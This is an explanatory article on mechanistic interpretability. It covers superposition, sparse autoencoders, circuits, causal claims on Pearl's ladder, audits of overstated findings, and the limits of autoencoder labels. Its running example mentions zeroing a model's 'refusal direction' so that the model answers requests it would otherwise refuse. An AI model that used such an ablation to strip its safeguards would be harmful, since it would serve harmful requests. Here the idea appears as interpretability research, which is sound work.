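# What interpretability claims about learned features and circuits can license

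## Features, circuits and how researchers study them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computation inside it. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what each layer does. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes down the method the trained network follows. Researchers try to recover that method, and they usually describe it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, or a variable in the computation, that the network supposedly represents internally. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. Researchers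 use both words in several senses, and how much a finding establishes depends partly on which sense the researcher intends.

### Activations and neurons

For each input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers called its activations. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A neuron is one entry in the list, or one axis of that space. A direction in the space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons' activations.

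Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

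$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector. Because the model sums the contributions, a researcher can delete or replace one of them and then run the rest of the computation.

Single neurons were the natural place to start looking for features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made three claims in *Zoom In* (2020). The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, often to individual neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The researchers called all three speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells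 in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Their best case was a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. When the researchers optimised an image to excite one of these neurons, the image filled with curves. The photographs that excited it most contained curves at the expected angle, and drawn curves also excited it. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. The weights into the neuron from an earlier layer were arranged along a curve, and neurons in later layers used its output to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set weights by hand according to their theory, and the result behaved much like the original. They conceded that the neurons might also respond to some rare second stimulus, but few later claims about features rest on so many independent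 checks. They described their evidence that the same features recur across models as anecdotal.

InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret one neuron at a time. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and researchers can't separate these by looking at the weight alone.

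### Superposition

One circuit in *Zoom In* suggested where the mixing comes from. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions can therefore store far more features than it has neurons. These features interfere with one another, since activity along one direction registers faintly along the others. If each feature is sparse, meaning that it is absent from most inputs, two features are seldom active at once and the interference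 stays small.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to watch this happen. It squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network discard small amounts of interference. Training minimises the squared error for each feature, weighted by an importance the researchers assign. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depends on sparsity, which is how often each feature is absent. When every feature is always present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon.

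Because the researchers had chosen the features, they knew that this model used superposition. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues allowed and Barez and colleagues repeat four years later. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that it occurs. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input has one of four equally common features, and each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

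Superposition also explains why many researchers stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit and began to look for directions. In the residual stream they had little choice, because its axes are not special. One could rotate them all, undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights, and have exactly the same model. Inside an MLP, by contrast, the neuron axes are special because a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

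### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds thousands of features along overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return more directions than the space has dimensions, which older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot do. An SAE is a small network, separate from the model under study, that researchers train to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. The units in this set are called latents, and the set is called the dictionary.

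Take an activation vector $x$. The encoder computes how active each latent $i$ is, and the decoder adds up the directions $d_i$ of the active latents to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each latent thus has two vectors, $w_i$, which governs when it fires, and $d_i$, which is what it contributes when it does. Training minimises

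$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right]$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty is meant to reduce the number of active latents, but it applies to the size of the activations because the number changes in jumps, which give gradient descent no slope to follow. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the latent's direction, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave as many latents active as before. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active latents.

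The method scales to commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent in the largest autoencoder fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. About 65% of the latents in that autoencoder never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

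An autoencoder is trained to find a compact way to rewrite a model's activations. Its loss function does not measure what the latents mean or what the model does next. A person or another language model later labels a latent "Golden Gate Bridge" by reading the passages on which it fires and guessing what they share. That label is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong even when the reconstruction is excellent.

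### What "feature" refers to

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses of the word "feature": an individual neuron, a direction in activation space, a unit in an autoencoder's dictionary (now the most common use), or a node in a circuit. *Zoom In* defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, which covers nearly everything. Elhage and colleagues rejected that definition as too loose, since it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They also rejected "property that humans understand", because a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical regularity nobody has noticed yet. They tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

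Current definitions of a feature differ in how much they require. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the activations, or of a re-description of them, and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues count a structure as a feature of a concept only if its activation both predicts the concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A direction that researchers have only located is therefore a feature under the first definition but still a candidate under the second. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition, and they call dictionary units "latents" to avoid prejudging whether they are features. This usage is worth keeping because an autoencoder can have a latent without the network representing a corresponding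 feature.

All four uses also blur a distinction that philosophers of mind draw between the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that does the representing) and its content (the thing it represents). On a map, the vehicle is the printed line and the content is the road. Iwan Williams pointed out in a 2024 essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, that the founding papers of the field use "feature" for both. *Zoom In* says that networks "consist of" features, which places features inside the model, but it also says that neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are in the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, but they also call curve detectors a feature.

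The slip matters because claims about vehicles and claims about contents need different evidence. Finding a direction that becomes active on pictures of dogs identifies a possible vehicle, but doesn't establish whether its content is *dog*, *fur* or *fluffy thing in the foreground*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers still dispute what would settle such a question even for animal brains: the inputs that activate the state, the behaviour it leads to, or something else.

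### Circuits

*Zoom In* defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. The definition has loosened for transformers, where the nodes may be attention heads, whole MLPs or autoencoder latents, and an edge may stand for any flow of information from one node to another.

Barez and colleagues distinguish two research programmes that both report "circuits". In the first, researchers collect prompts that exercise some ability, such as working out who received the object in a sentence about giving, and search for the smallest set of components that still performs well on them. The resulting circuit is a claim about that whole set of prompts. In the second, researchers trace how latents combine to produce the model's next word on a single prompt, so the circuit is a claim about that prompt alone.

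### Four methods

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from those activations, but not that the network uses it.

In *ablation*, researchers remove a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and measure how the output changes. A change shows that the component matters under those conditions. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that later components can partly compensate for the removal, so the measured effect combines the loss with the compensation.

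In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs, although the size of the change can depend on the researchers' choice of second input and metric.

In *steering*, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs, to push its behaviour one way. Even if adding a direction reliably makes the model refuse requests, other things may also cause refusal, and the model may not normally use that direction when it refuses.

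Suppose a team finds a direction in a chat model's activations and names it the refusal feature. The team could make a descriptive claim that activity along this direction is higher when a prompt asks for help with a crime than when it asks for a recipe. It could make a predictive claim that the model will refuse a new prompt when activity along this direction passes a set threshold. It could also make a causal claim that removing this direction from the activations makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

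Members of the team might establish any of these and still disagree about what they have found. Features are posits, entities that a theory assumes in order to explain or predict, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about how to interpret posits. Realism is the view that a theory's success gives good reason to believe in the things or structures it posits. Instrumentalism is the view that posits are tools for prediction and control, judged by their usefulness rather than their truth.

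## Descriptive, predictive and causal claims, and the evidence each needs

The team that found a refusal direction might describe the model with it, predict refusals from it, or say that it causes them. Each claim concerns a different number. Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity that would answer a question. Write *a* for a prompt's activity along the direction. The descriptive claim is about a difference between two averages:

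$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{crime prompt}] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipe prompt}]$$

To estimate it, the team needs activations from a representative sample of both kinds of prompt. The predictive claim is about how often a rule with threshold *t* gives the right answer:

$$\Pr(\text{the model refuses exactly when } a > t)$$

Here the team needs prompts that played no part in choosing *t*, drawn from the setting where it means to use the rule. The averages can differ clearly while the two groups still overlap too much for any threshold to sort them. The causal claim compares the model with an altered copy of itself:

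$$\Pr(\text{refuses} \mid do(a := 0)) - \Pr(\text{refuses})$$

The *do* means that the researchers intervene to set *a* to zero and let the rest of the computation run. To support the causal claim, they need runs with the direction removed and some reason to think that removing it disturbed nothing else that matters for refusal.

An estimand must specify the prompts being averaged over and, for a causal claim, the interventions too. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In both networks, Asiaee replaced the values of some of those units with their values on a different image, then checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when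 the chance was 50%. The reduced network was the same in both cases, so a figure for its fidelity means little without the swap rate.

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. Association concerns how variables are related in data collected without intervening. Intervention concerns what happens, on average, when someone changes a variable. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had a variable been different. In general, evidence from one level does not settle questions at the level above.

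Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with refusal. In the table, *h* stands for a layer's activations, *y* for whether the model refuses, and $(x_0, h_0, y_0)$ for the prompt, activations and output of one recorded run. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

| Rung | Question | A positive result licenses | It does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Is $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? | "Refusal is decodable from this layer." | "The model represents refusal here", or "this layer computes refusal." |
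| Intervention | Does $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ differ from $p(y)$? | "Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions." | "This is *the* refusal mechanism", or "it will work on new jailbreaks." |
| Counterfactual | In a run where a jailbreak succeeded, which $\tilde{h}$ would make $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ a refusal? | "On this run, that change would have caused a refusal." | "The same change would work on other prompts." |

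The rungs do not correspond one-to-one to descriptive, predictive and causal claims. The team's descriptive and predictive claims both belong on the lowest rung, because both concern undisturbed runs. But the prediction "if we delete this direction, refusals will fall below 5%" belongs on the middle rung. Causal claims belong on the middle rung if they concern an average and on the top rung if they concern a single run. Some descriptions do not belong on any rung, such as the value of a weight, which a researcher can look up.

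It is easy to show that a component has a causal effect, because almost any component has some effect on the output. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which merely reproduces the network's architecture. A causal claim becomes informative when it gives the size of the effect, compares it with that of other components, or specifies what the effect is on.

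### Two networks that look the same until someone intervenes

In each of two imaginary networks, an early layer detects harmful requests and switches on a direction in a later layer. In network A, the output layers read that direction. In network B, they read the early detector through the residual stream, and nothing reads the direction. Each network refuses 90% of prompts when the signal its output layers read is on and 10% when it is off, with the exceptions depending on other details of the prompt. Each network receives 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful.

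| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction on, model refuses | 450 | 450 |
| Direction on, model complies | 50 | 50 |
| Direction off, model refuses | 50 | 50 |
| Direction off, model complies | 450 | 450 |
| Total refusals after setting the direction to zero | 100 | 500 |

We can't tell these networks apart using any statistic about the detector, the direction and refusal in undisturbed runs, however many prompts we run. A rule that predicts refusal from the direction is right 90% of the time in both. Setting the direction to zero distinguishes them, because network A stops responding differently to harmful prompts and network B behaves as before. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that in real models, a layer whose activations predict refusal may drive refusal, or an earlier layer may drive both those activations and refusal.

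### Counterfactuals and rerunning the network

Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about counterfactual claims, the top rung, which they say "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is a reasonable view in medicine. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent recovery in the half who would have recovered anyway. A trial that compares two groups gives the same result in both cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug.

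Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions of the case from what actually happened, and is the hard step when the case is a patient. Action changes the variable of interest. Prediction computes the new outcome with the background conditions held fixed.

Recovering the background conditions is nearly trivial for a neural network, because the researcher has a record of the input, and fixing the input fixes every internal value, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activations had been the ones it computes for "The Colosseum is in". A researcher can find out by inserting the Colosseum activations and running the remaining layers. If the output is "Rome", the model would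 have output "Rome". Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural model that the other steps require, but the network is itself the structural model. Mueller, the second author of their paper, had already called counterfactuals "easy to obtain" in neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), since researchers control the whole computation.

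Chance does come in when a model writes text. The network gives every possible next token a score, and a separate sampler picks one at random, favouring high scores. If researchers edit the model and generate again, they get a fresh sample, which may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the edit. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, deal with this by writing the choice of token as

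$$w_t = \arg\max_w \left[\ell_t(w) + U_t(w)\right]$$

where $\ell_t(w)$ is the score of token *w* and $U_t(w)$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which reproduces the model's usual probabilities. Given a finished text, they infer noise that could have produced it and reuse that noise in the edited model. The method showed that edits aimed at one property, such as gender, also changed unrelated completions. It depends on an assumption, because other ways of writing the sampler can give the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. Researchers who saved the sampler's random numbers can avoid the assumption by replaying them.

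Knowing what a network would have output without a component doesn't settle whether that component helped cause the actual output. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, but her rock may still have been what broke it. Similarly, some attention heads take over when a researcher ablates another, so the output can stay the same even if the ablated head helped produce it in the original run.

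Causal claims are harder to test when they are about a concept rather than activations, such as the claim that a model would have admitted its mistake if it had been more honest. The network has no number labelled "honesty" for a researcher to raise, so someone has to decide which activations represent honesty and which values count as more of it. Different decisions can give different answers for the same run. Joshi and colleagues show that the data may do little to constrain this choice. If the honest examples used to find a direction are also the more formal ones, the direction fits the label "formality" as well as "honesty". Only examples that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest, could separate the two.

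Their pessimism is therefore justified for claims about concepts but mistaken for claims about named activations. Claims about average effects, one rung below counterfactuals on the causal ladder, have the same problem. For example, "Making the model more honest raises the rate of admissions" also requires specifying which change in activations counts as making the model more honest.

### Validating a result and identifying a cause

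A causal quantity is identified when the evidence and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Validation is weaker and requires only that a proposed explanation score well on a test. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers routinely report validation as though it were identification.

Some of Asiaee's results show the difference, although they served another purpose. Asiaee tested GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Asiaee patched a chosen set of attention heads from the clean run into a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the lost performance this restored. Sets of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all recovered 96% or 97% on average, and the test certified an average recovery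 of at least 95% for each set. Since all five sets scored this well, a high score is not enough to identify one of them as *the* circuit.

More data would not choose among them. When a score lies between 0 and 1 and the number of runs *n* is fixed in advance, the average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 5,000 runs give a margin of about 0.02, and more runs shrink it further. That margin covers sampling error only. A team that mistook network B for network A on the strength of a correlation would stay mistaken however many prompts it collected. Asiaee accordingly presents the method as a solution to estimation and not to identification.

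Each method relies on its own assumptions to close the gap, and Lin and Liu list the ones that the usual scores do not test. A patching effect may flow through a parallel pathway that the model does not normally use. Steering can show that an autoencoder latent affects behaviour without showing that the dictionary is the only one that would fit. When researchers search for a match between a network and an algorithm, a high score may reflect the flexibility of the search. If ablating a neuron changes nothing, the relevant information may be spread over many neurons.

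### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, extracted each claim and assigned a rung to its method and a rung to its wording. "Predicts" counted as rung one, "causally affects" as rung two, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as rung three. A claim had a gap if its wording ranked higher than its method. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one rung in 76 claims, which typically described patching results in rung-three language, and two rungs in the other 23. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the gaps.

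When the researchers reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on the word "the" or a conventional verb, the share of claims with a gap fell to 47.0%, and they give 47–54% as the robust range. Their replication suggests much more uncertainty. Seven language models classified the claims under the same written rules, and the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models. Opus 4.5, this time using a fixed prompt, found a gap in 42%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording, below the 0.6 standard the researchers had set beforehand.

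The scoring also determined part of the result in advance. In the published breakdown, 36 claims rest on observational methods, 150 on interventional ones and none on counterfactual ones, so any claim with rung-three (counterfactual) wording counted as a gap, however good the experiment. The phrase "the circuit" also suggests that there is only one, and elsewhere in the paper Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a question of identification, not of rungs. They describe the audit as a pilot that measures how easily readers could take the wording too strongly, which is about as much as it can support, and they warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The audit is also hard for outsiders to check because they have not published the list of papers.

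Lin and Liu examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. A single coder reviewed ten papers they chose on circuits, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part. None included a full test that could have shown its causal claim to be false. Five used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, three did so with caveats, and the two that distinguished them were both critiques of existing methods.

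A larger audit, covering 30 papers, is weaker evidence. Two people coded the papers from titles, abstracts and publication details alone. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, but they couldn't tell from an abstract whether the main text had one. They judged that 19 papers substituted validation for identification under a strict rule and 26 under a permissive one. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 again means chance agreement), was 0.43 on that question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, since clear statements would have been easy to code. But the abstracts may equally have contained too little information to code reliably.

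The paper also makes mistakes about the work it audits. It places the autoencoder study by Bricken and colleagues in GPT-2, but they studied a one-layer transformer. It criticises the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on the Mary-and-John task for not addressing a worry about parallel pathways, but the paper it cites for that worry is from 2024. Wang and colleagues had also reported parallel pathways themselves, in the form of backup heads, which Mueller credits them with discovering. These errors don't undermine the distinction between validation and identification, but they are a reason to check any entry in the audit before relying on it.

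### Proposed reporting rules

Joshi and colleagues offer authors a seven-item checklist. Authors name their estimand, mark the rung of their method and the rung of their claim, and confirm that the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's. If it is lower, they run stronger experiments or weaken the wording. They then list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the variations under which they tested the result, and the models and tasks to which it applies.

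The checklist should be corrected before anyone adopts it, because it conflicts with the audit in the same paper. It gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim, but in the audit "encodes" is a rung-three (counterfactual) claim. A probing paper that said "the model encodes part of speech" would therefore pass the checklist but have a two-rung gap between claim and evidence in the audit. Interchange interventions are also classified differently, as counterfactual evidence in the checklist and interventional evidence in the audit.

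Lin and Liu propose five rules:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, report a test or a sensitivity analysis, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

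They expect the complaint that authors will fill such sections with boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should look for real assumptions and tests. Asiaee would add the distributions of inputs and interventions, a measure of uncertainty that stays valid if researchers check results as they come in, and a correction for scanning many components and reporting the best. Software could do some of the checking. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model reads a circuit explanation and looks for explicit evidence on each item in a list. Such a tool can check whether a paper mentions an assumption, which is easier than checking whether the assumption is true.

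A report on the refusal direction that followed these rules might read as follows, with invented numbers. Setting the direction to zero at layer 12 lowered refusals from 92% to 15% on 500 harmful English prompts. The causal interpretation assumes that the removal damaged nothing else the model needs in order to refuse. As a partial test, the team removed equally large components along random directions, and refusals stayed above 90%; a large drop would have counted against the assumption. The team has not ruled out other directions with the same effect or tested jailbreaks.

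## What a learned feature describes

Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge latent, and a simple description of it is that Claude 3 Sonnet represents the bridge in its middle layer. To reach that description, they recorded the layer's activations on a large sample of text, trained an autoencoder on them, and labelled the latent.

Recording is the most secure step, because anyone with the model and the text can compute the activations again. But researchers choose the text, and an autoencoder may pick up regularities in it that the model never learned to track. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives the example of a language model trained on a corpus without Wikipedia. Nothing in that training would lead the model to reserve a direction for Wikipedia's citation syntax. But an autoencoder trained on the model's activations over text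 that includes Wikipedia will probably learn a latent for that syntax, because the latent helps compress the activations.

Even the selection of activations from a single corpus affects what a sparse autoencoder learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on randomly chosen activations with ones trained on activations chosen to lie far apart. Random selection generally gave better reconstructions, but choosing activations that lay far apart gave latents with better-scoring labels in 79% of comparisons.

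### Why reconstruction cannot fix the units

Write *D* for the matrix whose columns are the latents' directions and *f* for the list of latent activations, and leave out the constant term, so that the reconstruction is *Df*. For any invertible matrix *M*,

$$Df = (DM^{-1})(Mf)$$

For any invertible matrix $M$, the dictionary $DM^{-1}$ with activations $Mf$ gives exactly the same reconstruction as the dictionary $D$ with activations $f$. Similarly, a point 3 km east and 1 km north of a town is also about 2.8 km north-east and then 1.4 km south-east of it, and you can't tell from its position which pair of directions the mapmaker used. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that nobody can recover underlying variables from observations without assuming additional structure.

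Sparsity is an assumption of that kind. Most remixings turn a short list of active latents into a long one, so requiring short lists rules them out. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which only one dictionary is possible. The theorem requires that each activation vector be an exact sum of at most *k* directions, and that no two different lists of *k* latent activations produce the same vector. If the data also contain enough different combinations of latents, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents.

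The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples, where *n* is the number of latents. For a modest dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, that number has more than 360 digits. Far fewer may do in practice. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 16 features, three active at a time, the formula asks for 940,800 examples, but autoencoders that keep only the *k* most active latents (TopK autoencoders) recovered the true directions almost perfectly from 50,000. The other conditions are harder to meet. Autoencoders trained on language models do not reconstruct activations exactly, and nobody knows whether the features inside a language model occur in enough different combinations.

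### When the sparsest units are the wrong ones

Suppose that a network has two features with perpendicular directions *a* and *b*, each of length 1, and that they always occur together at strength 1. Every activation vector containing them includes the sum *a* + *b*, which has length √2. An autoencoder can represent this sum in two ways without any error:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Sparsity penalty |
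|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for *a* and *b* | Two, each at strength 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One merged latent, direction (*a* + *b*)/√2 | One, at strength √2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Training favours one merged latent over two separate ones. This is also true of a TopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty but limits how many latents can be active at once, because the merged latent counts only once towards that limit.

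If one neuron in the next layer reads only *a* and another reads only *b*, the network treats them as two variables. The autoencoder will still merge them, because its loss does not depend on the next layer's weights, where that distinction lies. The merged latent describes the recorded activations correctly and compactly, but it does not show that the network uses *a* and *b* separately. More text in which *a* and *b* occur together would not separate them.

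Enlarging a dictionary can replace simple latents with compound ones, even when the features being combined don't always occur together. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to cover them, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one has to be active.

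A related problem arises when one feature implies another, the way being the word "short" implies starting with S. An autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by building the "starts with S" direction into its latent for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They first produced it in a simulation with four perpendicular features. A four-latent autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

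Chanin and colleagues then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent fires on most words beginning with S and detects them fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but a latent for that word does, and contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent would have. The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Someone who read only the passages on which the general latent fires would not see that it misses some S words.

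Feature splitting is often less harmful. In another of the Gemma autoencoders, one latent fires on words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on words that begin with a capital "L". A researcher can easily recombine the two latents, and may prefer the finer distinction. Splitting causes more trouble when no latent is left for the general concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation.

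### What a label score measures

Since a dictionary may have millions of latents, researchers usually use language models to label them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives up to 15 passages on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5. In other versions, the model judges whether the right words have been highlighted, or predicts how strongly the latent fires on each word.

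A high score means that the description helps to predict when the latent fires, but other descriptions may do so too. "The Golden Gate Bridge" and "landmarks in San Francisco" would score almost equally well if the non-activating passages came from random web pages. Separating them would require passages about Alcatraz.

The balanced test also makes labels for rare latents look better than they are. Suppose a label correctly classifies 90% of activating passages and 90% of the others, for a score of 0.90. If the latent fires on 1% of ordinary passages, it will fire on ten out of 1,000. The label will pick out nine of these, along with 99 on which the latent doesn't fire. The score therefore doesn't show that the latent fires whenever the labelled concept is present.

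### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good labels require a trained network. They used the Pythia family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token, and another randomised those too. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

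They trained autoencoders on all of these and scored the labels of 100 latents from each. The control scored near chance. The randomised networks scored much closer to the trained one, and their results overlapped for the largest model. The gap between the two was wider for the smallest models.

Random weights still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word. One latent from a fully randomised network fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the labelling model described it as a latent for people or entities with authority over something. Many latents from randomised networks fire on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues show that an average label score can't establish whether a network learned what the labels describe. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks,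 where latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens and some of these latents still have accurate labels.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained roughly two-thirds of the variance. A fairly good reconstruction therefore doesn't show how many of the true features an autoencoder has found.

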